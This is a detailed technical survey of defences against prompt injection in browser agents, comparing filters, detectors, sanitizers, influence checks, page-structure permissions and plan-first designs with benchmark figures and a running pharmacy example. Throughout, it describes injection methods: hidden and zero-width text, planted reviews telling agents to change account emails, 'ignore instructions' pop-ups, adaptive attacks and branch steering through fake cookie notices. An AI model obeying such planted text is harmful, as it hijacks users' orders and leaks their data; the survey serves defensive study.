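OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. Tech Digest reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had said earlier that month that such attacks may never be fully mitigated, for the reason David C gave in his comparison with SQL injection. Willison had gone further in October 2025, calling himself "deeply skeptical" of browser agents as a whole.

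The Decoder suggests that Opus 5 may have solved the problem in browsers, while OpenAI and the National Cyber Security Centre doubt that anyone can rule out every attack. These views don't really conflict, because The Decoder is describing how rarely attacks succeed. Tests include a limited number of attacks, so a model could block every attack in every published test and still have an undiscovered weakness.

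The remaining risk may be small enough for an ordinary user to accept. Suppose the pharmacist's agent reads 200 pages on each of 250 working days, or 50,000 pages a year. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about one page in 100,000, so the agent would encounter one about every two years. If it obeyed 0.2% of them, it would be hijacked about once in 1,000 years. Most injections now on the web are also cruder than those in the tests. People accept larger risks from email fraud. OpenAI says it aims to make attacks so difficult and costly that the real-world risk falls.

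By the same calculation, the developer would expect about 1,000 hijacked agents a year if it had a million such users. The calculation assumes that the pharmacist encounters injections only by chance, but someone who wanted her patients' records could post in the forums she reads or email her every day, changing the text until one worked. Khodayari and colleagues' count is also a lower bound, and criminals would have more reason to plant injections if more people used browser agents.

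The acceptable attack success rate also depends on what the agent can do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% rate as a meaningful risk. That rate might be tolerable for an agent that is logged out and summarising a forum, since the worst result is usually a bad summary. But even 0.2% may be too high for an agent that can order controlled drugs or send out medical records.

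Some researchers design defenses on the assumption that the model will fail. *SPIDES* (2026) describes a browser-agent design that tracks where information comes from and where it may go. It assumes failure because safety training works unevenly across models and adaptive attacks can bypass it. Its evaluation lets an attacker choose the model's response whenever untrusted content has reached the model. A pharmacy system built to that standard would have to stop an agent that had read the forum thread from sending out patient data, even if its model scored well on injection tests.

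## Removing suspicious text before the model reads it

An agent that asks the pharmacist to confirm every order still reads any instructions on a planted page. A filter is meant to remove these instructions before the page enters the model's context. Detectors flag or block a whole page, while sanitizers cut out suspicious passages and pass on the rest. Both can also remove legitimate text needed for the answer, and the user may never learn that it existed.

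### Three ways to clean a page

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested three lightweight defences on 6,200 pages made to resemble social media posts. For each question, a search returned the five best-matching passages, and an open model with 7 to 70 billion parameters answered from them. Guo and Wei always prompted the model not to follow instructions in the passages.

- Normalizing replaces unusual forms of characters with standard ones and strips out invisible characters. It targets instructions that use invisible or look-alike characters.
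- Sanitizing removes hidden elements, text placed off the screen and risky attributes from the page's code, but keeps the visible text. It has to happen before conversion to plain text, which discards the styling that shows what was hidden.
- Quote-and-cite works on the answer instead of the page. The model may use only quoted passages and must cite one in every sentence, and the software makes it rewrite any sentence without a citation.

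The table shows how often the model followed the planted instruction.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitizing | Normalizing | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Text off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 4.6% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Labels for screen readers | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 5.1% |
| Text with zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
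| Average | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Normalizing and sanitizing each worked on the hiding places they were designed for and did almost nothing elsewhere. If they don't interfere with each other, together they would reduce the average attack success rate to about 10%, so quote-and-cite probably accounts for the rest of the drop to 4.7%. About half of the attacks that survived the defences were ordinary visible commands, which a sanitizer for hidden text doesn't remove. Quote-and-cite reduced the success rate of those commands by 78%.

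Guo and Wei used an automated detector to determine whether the model had obeyed. They say that people checked 1,200 of its results, but the counts they report add up to 1,400, so at least one of these figures is wrong. When they scored a sample using only human labels, the average changed by at most 0.8 percentage points.

The two cleaning steps had little effect on search ranking. Mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first relevant result is always at the top and 0.5 if it is always second, fell from 0.462 to 0.450 on clean pages. The share of questions that the system could answer fell by 1.8 and 2.2 percentage points, presumably one figure for each type of search tested. Guo and Wei consider the loss of utility negligible, but it amounts to about 200 lost answers per 10,000 questions. If a planted page appeared in the results for one question in a thousand, cleaning would prevent only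 one or two successful attacks in those 10,000.

Sanitizing added 31 milliseconds to a typical response time of about one second, and normalizing added 5. Guo and Wei give no separate figures for quote-and-cite. It may well add more delay, since the model sometimes has to write a sentence twice, and the model may also leave out true statements that it can't cite. A further step, in which the model criticised and rewrote its answer, lowered attack success by another 0.6 points but also lowered performance on answerable questions by 1.1 points.

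Normalizing text can also change numbers. NFKC, a Unicode normalization form, turns "1½ tablets" into "11⁄2 tablets" and 10⁶ into 106. A medical agent would need to convert fractions and exponents into a form that keeps their values before normalizing the text.

### A detector trained on realistic pages

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for browser agents that Perplexity released. It runs whenever a tool returns text that a stranger could have written. It checks the original page rather than a summary, which an attacker could already have influenced. It splits a long page into pieces, checks them in parallel and blocks the whole page if any piece looks malicious. The agent then receives a note that explains the block without repeating the attack.

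The team based its training and test pages on text from real websites and added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as code comments, hidden form fields and text for screen readers. Detectors trained without these features learned to recognise common attack vocabulary and did poorly on realistic pages. Across more than 20 detectors, average accuracy fell from 90.2% on pages with none of these features to 81.2% on pages with three.

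The BrowseSafe detector caught 84.1% of the attacks in a test of 3,680 pages. PromptGuard 2, a much smaller detector from Meta, caught about 22%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught about 80% when allowed to reason, but took more than 20 seconds per page, while BrowseSafe took less than one. BrowseSafe did worst when instructions were hidden in places that its training data hadn't covered, and its F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.788.

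The test included no agent, so it didn't measure how much BrowseSafe lowers the attack success rate or how many tasks an agent would still complete. The missed attacks might also be more dangerous than average. Attacks written to fit the visible text were harder for the detectors to catch than obvious hidden commands, and they may also be harder for an agent to recognise.

Zhang and colleagues say they set the detector to flag 1% of honest pages, but their published scores imply about 1.7%. They also tested the detector only on whole pages. If a page were split into ten pieces, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the page would have a 9.6% chance of being blocked. Long documents, such as full drug labels, would be wrongly blocked most often.

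### Rare attacks and many false alarms

When attacks are rare, even a filter with a small false-positive rate can remove far more clean pages than injected ones. Khodayari and colleagues found an injection on about 10 pages per million. At that rate, a filter that catches 90% of injected pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would remove about nine injected pages and 10,000 clean pages from every million, or about 1,100 clean pages for each injected page caught.

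In BrowseSafe's own test, 97.8% of its alarms were right, but the figure is that high because roughly half of the test pages contained attacks. If 10 pages per million contained attacks, only about one alarm in 2,000 would be right.

Models also followed only 3.9% of Khodayari and colleagues' plain-text injections. At that rate, the hypothetical filter would remove about 28,000 legitimate pages for each successful injection it prevented.

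But a crawl of the web doesn't show how common injected pages are in search results. The sum changes completely if an attacker gets a page into the results for a particular question:

| Setting | Injected pages per million read | Injected pages caught | Honest pages removed | Honest pages removed per injected page caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the crawl | 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 1,100 |
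| Search results with one injected page in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 11 |
| A targeted question with one injected page in ten results | 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 0.1 |

The filter would remove equal numbers of honest and injected pages if about 1.1% of all pages were injected. A developer rarely knows which row applies to a given question.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what other pages the agent retrieved. Losing one page hardly matters if nine others give the same dose, but if the lost page is the only label for a new drug, the agent may have no reliable source left. With ten results per question and a 1% false-positive rate, the filter would remove at least one legitimate page for about one question in ten.

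A second check could reduce the number of honest pages lost. Zhang and colleagues propose sending borderline cases to a slower model that reasons about them. If that model checked every flagged page, cleared 95% of the false alarms and still recognised 90% of the real attacks, the number of honest pages lost from the crawl for each injected page caught would fall from 1,100 to about 60. The slower model would read only about 1% of all pages, so most questions would have no extra delay.

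### Removing a passage instead of the page

A sanitizer can do less damage than a detector when it makes a mistake, because it removes only part of the page. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds injected passages by giving a small model the page, instructing it to follow any instructions there, and having it generate a single token. It then examines the attention weights, which show how much the model drew on each part of the page to produce that token.

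High weights on several neighbouring words suggest a command. The software deletes the group of words with the highest weights if they exceed a threshold, then repeats the process up to five times. Another model answers the user's question from the remaining text. Wording that makes a model more likely to obey should also attract more attention, so an attacker's more effective commands should be easier to detect.

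Geng and colleagues used 100 examples from each of six sets of long-document tasks. The table shows results for four of these sets, with Llama-3.1-8B answering under an attack that combines several common tricks. Each pair gives the value without PISanitizer, then with it. Task scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Attack success | Score with no attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about several documents | 66% → 1% | 0.59 → 0.59 | 0.24 → 0.59 |
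| Questions about research papers | 92% → 0% | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.15 → 0.31 |
| Summaries of government reports | 97% → 0% | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.03 → 0.34 |
| Code completion | 73% → 0% | 0.42 → 0.42 | 0.15 → 0.37 |

PISanitizer removed less than one token from an average clean document and took about 1.8 seconds. It didn't fully restore performance on code under attack, perhaps because it deleted some legitimate code along with the injection.

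Other filters performed far worse on the same long documents. Two detectors, DataSentinel and AttentionTracker, flagged every clean document. PromptLocate and DataFilter, which remove suspicious passages, lowered the score for identifying the right passage among 30 from 1.00 to 0.27 and 0.33, respectively, with no attack present. Several of these filters were designed for shorter texts, so a developer can't assume that a filter's published false-positive rate will hold for long legal judgments or clinical guidelines.

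In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) tested a much simpler filter and measured both how often models obeyed instructions in the text and how much clean text the filter kept. They studied models that write questions about documents and answer them, to produce training material for other models. The answering models usually obeyed passages that looked like instructions, such as a policy notice or a fake system message. The filter deleted passages that matched a set of keywords and text patterns. It lowered the average obedience rate from 88% to 13% and kept nearly all the clean text.

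This is encouraging for a method that uses so few resources, but the models weren't answering users' questions from the live web. An attacker could also avoid the wording the filter detects, and a 13% rate is still high for an agent that can send email.

Cleaning may also help when there is no attacker. Alimaskina and colleagues inserted leftover web-page code that contained no instructions into documents. With some combinations of model and prompt, up to 94% of the questions the models generated were about the code instead of the document.

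### Filtering only when the agent is about to act

Most pages can't do much harm until an agent acts on them. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs its check only when the agent proposes a risky action, such as sending a message or making a payment. A small model estimates the probability of that action given the whole context, then again with the user's request removed, and again with each tool result removed in turn.

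The influence of a piece of text X on an action Y is the difference between two logarithms:

influence of X = log P(Y, given everything) − log P(Y, given everything except X)

By default, the filter intervenes if any tool result has more influence than the user's request. Suppose the pharmacist asks for a summary of a page, and the agent tries to order 100 boxes of a drug. In this invented example, the order has a probability of 0.6 with the whole context, 0.5 without her request and 0.001 without the page. The influence of her request is ln(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, and the influence of the page is ln(0.6/0.001), or 6.4, so the filter intervenes. If she had asked for the order herself, her request should have had more influence than the page, and the order would go ahead.

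When the filter intervenes, another model removes instructions from the suspicious text and keeps the relevant facts. The software also deletes the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the text, because that reasoning may already rely on the attacker's claims. The agent then chooses its action again. Keeping the old reasoning raised the average attack success rate from 0.29% to 1.75%.

Kim and colleagues tested three attack texts on AgentDojo. The table gives the range across the three, without and then with CausalArmor.

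| Model | Attack success | Utility with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.1–32.5% → 0.4–0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3–19.0% → 0–0.5% | 89.4% → 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1–8.9% → 0–0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% |

With the filter, utility fell by 6 to 7 percentage points for the two stronger models, although the paper describes it as preserved. Gemini 3 Pro completed six fewer of the 97 tasks. Some legitimate actions probably depended so heavily on a document that the filter wrongly flagged them as attacks.

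Filters that check everything did worse. PIGuard lowered utility to 65.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, and it also cut utility heavily in the AutoDojo tests. CausalArmor made tasks take 22% to 30% longer when there was no attack, while DRIFT, which cleans every tool result, made them take about five times as long.

CausalArmor saves this effort by running its filter only for risky actions. The filter doesn't run if a hidden instruction only makes the agent recommend a certain pharmacy. CausalArmor therefore suits an agent that can place orders better than one that only answers questions.

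### Keeping only what the question needs

*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) describes a filter that keeps the parts of a text most relevant to the question, instead of looking for instructions. The assumption is that an injected command will usually be about something else. For example, an order to write a shoe advertisement has little to do with a question about who designed a building.

MINE divides the text into pieces of one or more sentences. An embedding model then turns the question and each piece into vectors. The filter looks for a set of pieces with the highest value of

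−½ ln(1 − s²) − 0.4V

where s is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the pieces, and V measures how widely the pieces are scattered around that average. The first term rewards relevance and grows from 0.22 when s is 0.6 to 0.83 when s is 0.9. The second penalises pieces that don't fit with the others.

Comparing every possible set of pieces would take too long, so the software gives each piece a weight and adjusts the weights in 20 small steps. It then passes on the pieces with the highest weights, most relevant first. In the experiments, it kept five pieces of a short text and 40 of a long one.

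Phan and colleagues tested MINE on 694 questions, each with a short text and a longer version that averaged 4,032 words. With Llama-3.1-70B and five fixed types of attack, MINE lowered average attack success on the short texts from 70.5% to 0.6% and raised accuracy under attack from 39.4% to 91.9%. On the long texts, average attack success fell from 75.5% to 0.4% and accuracy under attack rose from 29.9% to 89.3%. Keeping the five pieces closest to the question, without considering how well they fit together, left attack success at 7.6% on the short texts. When there was no attack, accuracy on the short texts was 92.5% without MINE and 92.2% with it.

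The long texts make relevance filtering look easier than it is, because each consists of one passage that answers the question by itself, with thousands of words of related material added around it. Answering the pharmacist's question might require the interaction, the dose for patients with kidney disease and an exception in a footnote. Keeping forty sentences of 25 words would preserve only a quarter of a 4,000-word page, and the exception might be in the rest. Phan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of dividing text works poorly on tables and code, so dose tables add to the difficulty.

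MINE also does not protect against relevant false claims. A seller's statement that the antifungal doesn't interact with warfarin would closely match the pharmacist's question, so the filter might rank it first.

### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Four of the five systems also faced attackers who adapted in some way:

| Defence | Fixed attacks, with filter | Adaptive attacks, no filter | Adaptive attacks, with filter |
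|---|---|---|---|
| Normalizing, sanitizing and quote-and-cite, on 2,350 real web pages | 4.3% | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| PISanitizer, questions about several documents | 1% | 35–82% | 0–4% |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 0–0.1% | 88.9% | 3.7% |
| MINE, short texts | 0.6% | 90.2% | 4.8% |
| MINE, long texts | 0.4% | 98.9% | 23.2% |

These attackers had different amounts of knowledge, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. Guo and Wei tested a set of adaptive prompts but left tests of attackers who have full knowledge of the system's prompt for future work. The CausalArmor result comes from DoomArena, not AgentDojo. In DoomArena, a language model reads the agent's conversation and rewrites a shop's product data to suit that conversation. With no attack, CausalArmor reduced utility there from 73.6% to 71.0%. PIGuard allowed slightly more attacks, at 5.6%, and reduced utility to 55.1%.

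Kim and colleagues advise developers to keep the small model that judges influence secret, because an attacker who knew the model could test attacks on it. An attacker might also spread an instruction over several pages so that no single page had much influence.

Geng and colleagues tried six adaptive attacks against PISanitizer, including repeating the instruction and automatically searching for wording that receives little of the model's attention. None succeeded more than 4% of the time. The search had trouble finding wording that a model would follow while giving it little attention, which supports the idea behind the filter. A better search might still find some.

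MINE had the largest drop in performance. The attacker knew the whole method and, because the filter favors relevant text, planted two passages that matched the document's topic, one near each end. On long texts, accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 2.9% without the filter, but nearly one in four attacks succeeded.

### Whose sources disappear

False alarms affect some subjects more than others. Most of the matches in Google's scan were research papers and articles about prompt injection, because pages that explain an attack usually quote it.

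Suppose one in 200 harmless pages discusses prompt injection, and a filter flags all of those pages plus 0.5% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is only about 1%. This would barely affect a cooking assistant, but an expert security agent would lose every page about prompt injection. A sanitizer might keep an article but delete its quoted example of an injection, which could be the part the analyst needs.

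Google's team had people review pages. An agent can't wait for that, but a model could still judge whether a page gives an order or quotes one. CausalArmor would also leave the article unchanged unless the agent was about to take a risky action.

Clinical guidelines and equipment manuals raise a similar worry, because they consist largely of legitimate instructions. A guideline tells doctors to stop a drug, and a manual tells engineers to disconnect the power. The published tests offer some reassurance:

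- Guo and Wei included harmless commands in their test pages and product documentation among their real ones. Under adaptive attacks on the real pages, the changes in utility stayed within 2.5 percentage points of those under fixed attacks.
- PISanitizer didn't lower the scores for summaries of government reports, which often contain recommendations. But those scores measure overlap with a reference summary and could miss the loss of one important sentence.
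- MINE has no particular reason to remove a command if it is relevant to the question.

None of this work directly tests clinical guidelines. BrowseSafe's pages covered work tools, education, social media, entertainment and shopping, but not medicine or law. Geng and colleagues assume that documents generally contain no instructions, but manuals do contain them.

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asked an agent to follow the instructions in a landlord's notice, which announced a rent increase of 100. An attacker had added an order to send money elsewhere. CausalArmor removed the order, and the agent then updated the rent payment. The landlord had stated the increase as a fact. If the notice had instead told the tenant to change the payment, the model that cleaned the text might have removed that too, because it is prompted to remove instructions and keep facts.

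Removing one sentence from a page can be worse than blocking the whole page. If a sanitizer removes "Do not give with warfarin" from a guideline, the remaining text may suggest that the combination is safe, and the agent can cite a genuine guideline for a dangerous answer. If a detector blocks the whole page and tells the agent, the agent can look for another source. A hospital could easily check for this problem by running the filter on its own guidelines. It already trusts those documents, so every deletion is a false positive.

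### Lists of permitted and forbidden sites

Developers can also decide in advance which sites an agent may read. A list of forbidden sites takes little effort, but it blocks only sites already known to be a problem. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on only about one host in 12,000. Blocking all of those hosts would remove few useful sources, and many of their owners apparently wanted scrapers to stay away anyway, but the list would soon be out of date.

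A list of permitted sites excludes far more text than a filter for instructions does, including the seller's false claim about warfarin, which such a filter would pass. It wouldn't reliably stop honest pages from weakening refusals, a problem that filters on pages also handled poorly. It also wouldn't stop an instruction in a visitor's comment on a permitted site, as Brave's attack through Reddit showed.

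The effect of a list of permitted sites on answers depends on what it leaves out. Permitting only the ten most common sites in Amani and colleagues' data would discard nearly four fifths of ChatGPT's search results. A list chosen for quality, such as one of journals and cancer centres for the cancer patients' questions, might improve the answers by excluding sources that are too general. Zhao and colleagues didn't test this, because they only compared search with no search.

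Han and colleagues came closer to testing how much an agent's scores drop when it loses legitimate sources. They blocked Hugging Face in one run and allowed only older pages in another. But both restrictions could also have removed leaked exam answers, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing legitimate sources.

The loss probably varies by field. The regulator's label is hard to improve on as a source for the approved dose of an established drug, so an agent limited to a short list of sources may lose nothing. In security, the first account of a new flaw may appear on a researcher's own blog, and an agent restricted to government advisories would miss it until an agency wrote about it.

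A developer could treat the list as a preference instead of a strict limit. The agent would search the listed sites first, open others only if it found no answer, and filter the pages from those other sites more strictly. An attacker would then have the best chance with questions that no listed site answers, such as one about a drug released this spring.

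## Limiting the agent to the parts of a page its task needs

A list of permitted sites accepts or rejects a whole site, but one page on a drug wholesaler's site can mix the wholesaler's own text with sellers' descriptions, customer reviews and advertisements. Text filters look for wording that resembles an attack. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, describes software that instead evaluates each part of a page by its position in the page's structure, and gives a browser agent only the parts and buttons its task needs.

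### Reading a page from the outside in

A web page is a tree of containers. The outermost one holds the whole page, and inside it are containers for parts such as the menu, the product and the reviews, down to single buttons and sentences. Developers usually name these containers, and a name such as "review-card" or a heading such as "Customer reviews" often shows who wrote the text inside before a reader reaches it.

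Prismata processes each page in four steps before the agent sees it:

1. A model reads the user's task, and nothing from the page, and decides which kinds of content the task needs. The content can come from the site's developer, its users, sellers on the site, or outside sources such as advertisers.
2. For every button, link and form field, a model reads the task and the chain of containers that leads from the top of the page to that element. It decides whether the task needs the element. A planted review elsewhere on the page isn't in the chain, so it can't influence the decision.
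3. A model works down the tree and labels the source of each container. It sees the container and the ones that enclose it, but not the contents or the neighbours. When it meets a sign of untrusted text, such as the name "review-card", everything inside gets the same label unread.
4. Ordinary code removes the untrusted parts that the task doesn't need and makes the others read-only, so that the agent can see them but not click or type in them. If steps 2 and 3 give an element different permissions, the stricter one applies.

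The third step borrows from K. J. Biba's 1977 computer security model, which protects trusted data from less trusted data. Under its "no read down" rule, a process that handles trusted data may not read less trusted data, which could corrupt it. Under "no write up", a process that handles less trusted data may not change more trusted data. Prismata's labelling model therefore labels a container before reading its contents, and can't give anything inside more trust than the container has. For example, a review presented as an official notice from the wholesaler is still labelled as a review.

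The agent itself doesn't follow the first rule. If the task needs the reviews, the agent reads them, and any instruction planted in them reaches the model that chooses the next action. Prismata then depends on limiting what the agent can click.

The labelling is weak where untrusted text lies in the chain to a button with no sign before it. Villa and Tan looked for such cases in 5,664 pages, which contained 90,408 instances of untrusted content. Only 1,086 of these had something to click or fill in below them, and 94 of those had no earlier sign. Villa and Tan report the 94 as 0.1% of all instances, but they are 8.7% of the instances that could affect a control. Most of the 94 involved ordinary links, and following a link on a well-built site doesn't change anything. Language models helped label the pages for this count, so it could miss errors that Prismata's own models would also make.

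### An order and a question

Suppose the pharmacist asks her browser agent to order one blood pressure monitor from the wholesaler and names the model. Someone has planted a product review that tells AI agents to change the email address on the account.

The task names the product, so the first model classifies reviews and advertisements as unnecessary. Prismata keeps the order button because the chain to it runs through the product section and the order form. It disables the link to the account settings because the chain to that link runs through the page header and the account menu, which are unrelated to the order. It also identifies and removes the reviews container. The agent receives the product, the price and the order button.

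If she asks for the best-reviewed monitor instead, the reviews stay as read-only text. The agent might try to follow the planted instruction, but it can't open the account settings or reply to the review. It could still follow an instruction to order ten monitors or a different brand, because the task requires the order form.

Prismata's permissions apply to elements on the page. In the main tests, the agent couldn't enter a web address of its own. An agent that can enter addresses might still send data out by including it in one, so it would also need limits like those for the law firm's assistant.

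Now suppose she opens the wholesaler's page for the new antifungal and asks whether a nurse can crush the tablets for a patient with a feeding tube. The product information doesn't cover this, but a hospital pharmacist has answered the question in a comment that cites the manufacturer's study. The first model receives her question without the page, so it could reasonably predict that the product information will answer it. If the model therefore excludes users' text, Prismata removes the comment, and the agent reports that the page has no answer.

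Letting that model see the page would help it find the comment, but would also expose it to planted text. Prismata would probably have kept the comments if she had asked what other pharmacists say about crushing the tablets. On a forum, answering nearly any question requires users' text, so Prismata would have little to remove. An agent could ask for the comments after failing to find an answer, but Villa and Tan didn't test this.

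### What the tests measured

Villa and Tan tested an agent running on GPT-5.4-mini in WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of a shop, a forum, the software-development site GitLab and other sites. The attacks were pop-ups that offered a shortcut, claimed the task was complete, or told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent interacted with the planted content, for example by clicking its link.

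| Condition | Attack success, without → with Prismata | Tasks completed, without → with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 29.9% → 26.6% |
| Shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% → 0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100% → 0% | 0% → 19.9% |
| Average of the three attacks | 85.5% → 0.7% | 4.5% → 23.0% |

Under attack, the share of tasks the agent completed rose from about one in twenty to nearly one in four, close to the 26.6% it completed with Prismata and no attack.

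With no attack, Prismata lowered utility by 3.3 percentage points. The agent completed only about three tasks in ten without it, so the loss was about one in nine of the tasks the agent could do. At the same proportion, an agent that completes 90% of its tasks would lose about 10 points, though the real loss could be larger or smaller, depending on whether the harder tasks need more of the page. Villa and Tan don't report separately on tasks whose answers lie in users' text, where one would expect the greatest loss.

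The low starting utility is less of a problem for the attack results, since even a weak agent can click on a pop-up. But the pop-ups imitated advertisements, which few tasks need, so Prismata could usually remove them altogether. Planted text in reviews that the agent has to read would be a harder test. Villa and Tan also tried WASP, a benchmark of injections in web content, but its attacks succeeded only once in 42 cases without Prismata and never with it, too few successes to show much. In a further test on 20 tasks, pop-ups adapted to get past the defence succeeded 65% to 100% of the time without Prismata and never with it.

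Prismata tended to remove too much. A security expert labelled 20 pages by hand, and Villa and Tan compared these labels with those from six models. With labels from GPT-5.4-nano, Prismata removed 17.3% of the elements the expert would have kept, while the expert would have excluded only 1.3% of the elements it kept. Even when it reused stored labels, Prismata raised the cost of model calls for 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62.

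### Asking questions about hidden text

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep untrusted text away from the agent even when the task needs it. In place of a comment, the agent sees a placeholder marked "user comment". It can send a question about the comment to a second model, which reads the comment but can't act. The second model may return only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so it can't pass on an order to visit a malicious site.

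In the crushed-tablet example, the agent could ask whether the comment says crushing is safe and get a yes. It wouldn't learn that the comment also says to give the dose within half an hour unless it asked about timing. It also couldn't quote the comment or name the study.

On ten websites the researchers built, agents completed about as many tasks with the masking as without it, including tasks that depended on untrusted text. The median cost with masking was 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost without it. On GitLab, some questions needed an answer in words, such as what new feature a user was requesting. The researchers then allowed the second model to return text if the user approved it first, which restored the agents' full utility. The pharmacist could approve the comment about crushing tablets in the same way, but she would have to read it herself and recognise any planted instruction.

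The security guarantee requires a correct label on every untrusted part of the page. Nikolić and colleagues labelled most of their test sites by hand. *Secure-CUA* (2026), a similar design, also uses handwritten rules for each application. A model that labelled real pages from their structure, with all the text removed, missed none of the untrusted groups of elements on Reddit, about 6.9% on Booking.com and 10.5% on GitLab.

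### Writing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything from outside. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) calls it an important advance because it doesn't rely on models to enforce their own security. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software runs the program. When a step requires reading untrusted text, a second model, which can't call tools or change the program, reads it and returns a value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that a further layer checks each tool call against rules about where its data came from.

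If the pharmacist asks an agent to email a patient's doctor the maximum dose from a drug label, the program fetches the label, extracts the dose, and sends it to the doctor. A planted instruction to send the patient's records to someone else can't add a step to the program. This guarantee, known as control-flow integrity, holds even if the second model follows every instruction it reads.

This approach can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper about a competing defence, reports an adapted run of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but with no attack, the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw's completed 59. Because a competitor adapted CaMeL for this test, the result may understate its performance. The difficulty arises partly because the planner has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing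 any. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers need to add a description of the output's format to every tool. This takes modest effort for a fixed set of tools, but web pages have no common format to describe.

Plans become much longer when the agent works on a screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to operate ordinary computer programs. The planner had to prepare for every likely obstacle, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

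According to the paper, the defence keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, if a task counts as completed when any of five attempts succeeds. On the first attempt, the agent completed 31 (28%) of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently completed without the defence. This comparison is a little unfair to the defence, since Claude might not have completed all 109 again.

A successor called Baya recovers the lost utility by replacing the browser. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a documented list of operations for each site by hand, such as searching for a product or adding one to the basket. A model writes a program from these operations without seeing the live site. If the program fails, the model receives only a restricted error report, so text from the page can't reach it through the report. They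 measured utility on 581 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena, and attack success on WASP.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 seconds |
| Browser and list of operations, no fixed plan | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 seconds |
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 seconds |

About half of Baya's advantage over the ordinary browser agent came from the list of operations, since an agent with the list but no fixed plan also did better than the ordinary one. The ordinary agent scored 55.1%, so Prismata's starting point of 29.9% seems low even for this kind of benchmark, although the tasks and models differed.

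### Why research is hard to plan in advance

Baya works only on sites for which somebody has built the list of operations. Building the list may be worthwhile for a wholesaler's site where a hospital orders every day, but nobody can know in advance which sites an agent will need when it searches the web.

The planner also can't predict everything it will need to look up. Suppose the pharmacist's agent finds a warning on the antifungal's label about patients with a certain liver enzyme variant. A good researcher would check whether the warfarin patient has been tested for it and search for studies of the variant. A planner that had seen only the original question would probably not have included either step. It could prepare several searches and have the second model extract anything about warfarin, but it can't write a branch for every possible finding.

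The plan could include a step to search for whatever the second model suggests after reading the label. The sequence of actions would stay fixed, but the page's author could influence the query and therefore which pages the agent reads next. CaMeL's rules could block such queries, but that would remove the flexibility the step was meant to provide.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, argue that most web tasks don't need this flexibility. They judged that all of WebArena's tasks could follow a program written in advance, and that 81% needed no model while the program ran. But they assumed complete lists of operations, and WebArena's tasks take place on a few known sites. They would still use step-by-step agents for open-ended exploration. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly recommends advance plans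 for highly structured sites and step-by-step planning where the next action depends on what the agent finds.

Prismata is easier to combine with research because the agent still reads each page before choosing its next step. Planted text in a permitted part of the page can therefore influence that choice.

### False statements in permitted text

Neither Prismata nor CaMeL checks whether a statement is true. If a seller on the wholesaler's site writes that the antifungal has no known interactions, Prismata may keep the description because the pharmacist's question needs it. The agent can then repeat the claim without clicking anything it shouldn't. For this reason, Villa and Tan don't aim to defend against fake reviews, which they regard as a problem for the site's moderators.

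In CaMeL, the second model would extract "no known interactions" from the same description, and the program would put it in the answer as planned. A planted instruction could also make that model return a false summary or recommend a particular pharmacy. If the agent's whole task is to answer the question, an attacker who controls the summary may not need to change the plan.

False content can also change what an agent does. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already included a step to find and close cookie notices, so it clicked the fake one and opened the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering, because the attacker chooses among steps that the planner wrote. Comparing the screen with the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion didn't reliably stop such attacks.

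Masking limits the damage when an answer depends on many separate comments. Nikolić and colleagues' second model reads each comment in a fresh context, so a planted comment can't affect how it judges the others. But an attacker can still change the result for the planted comment, or write many of them.

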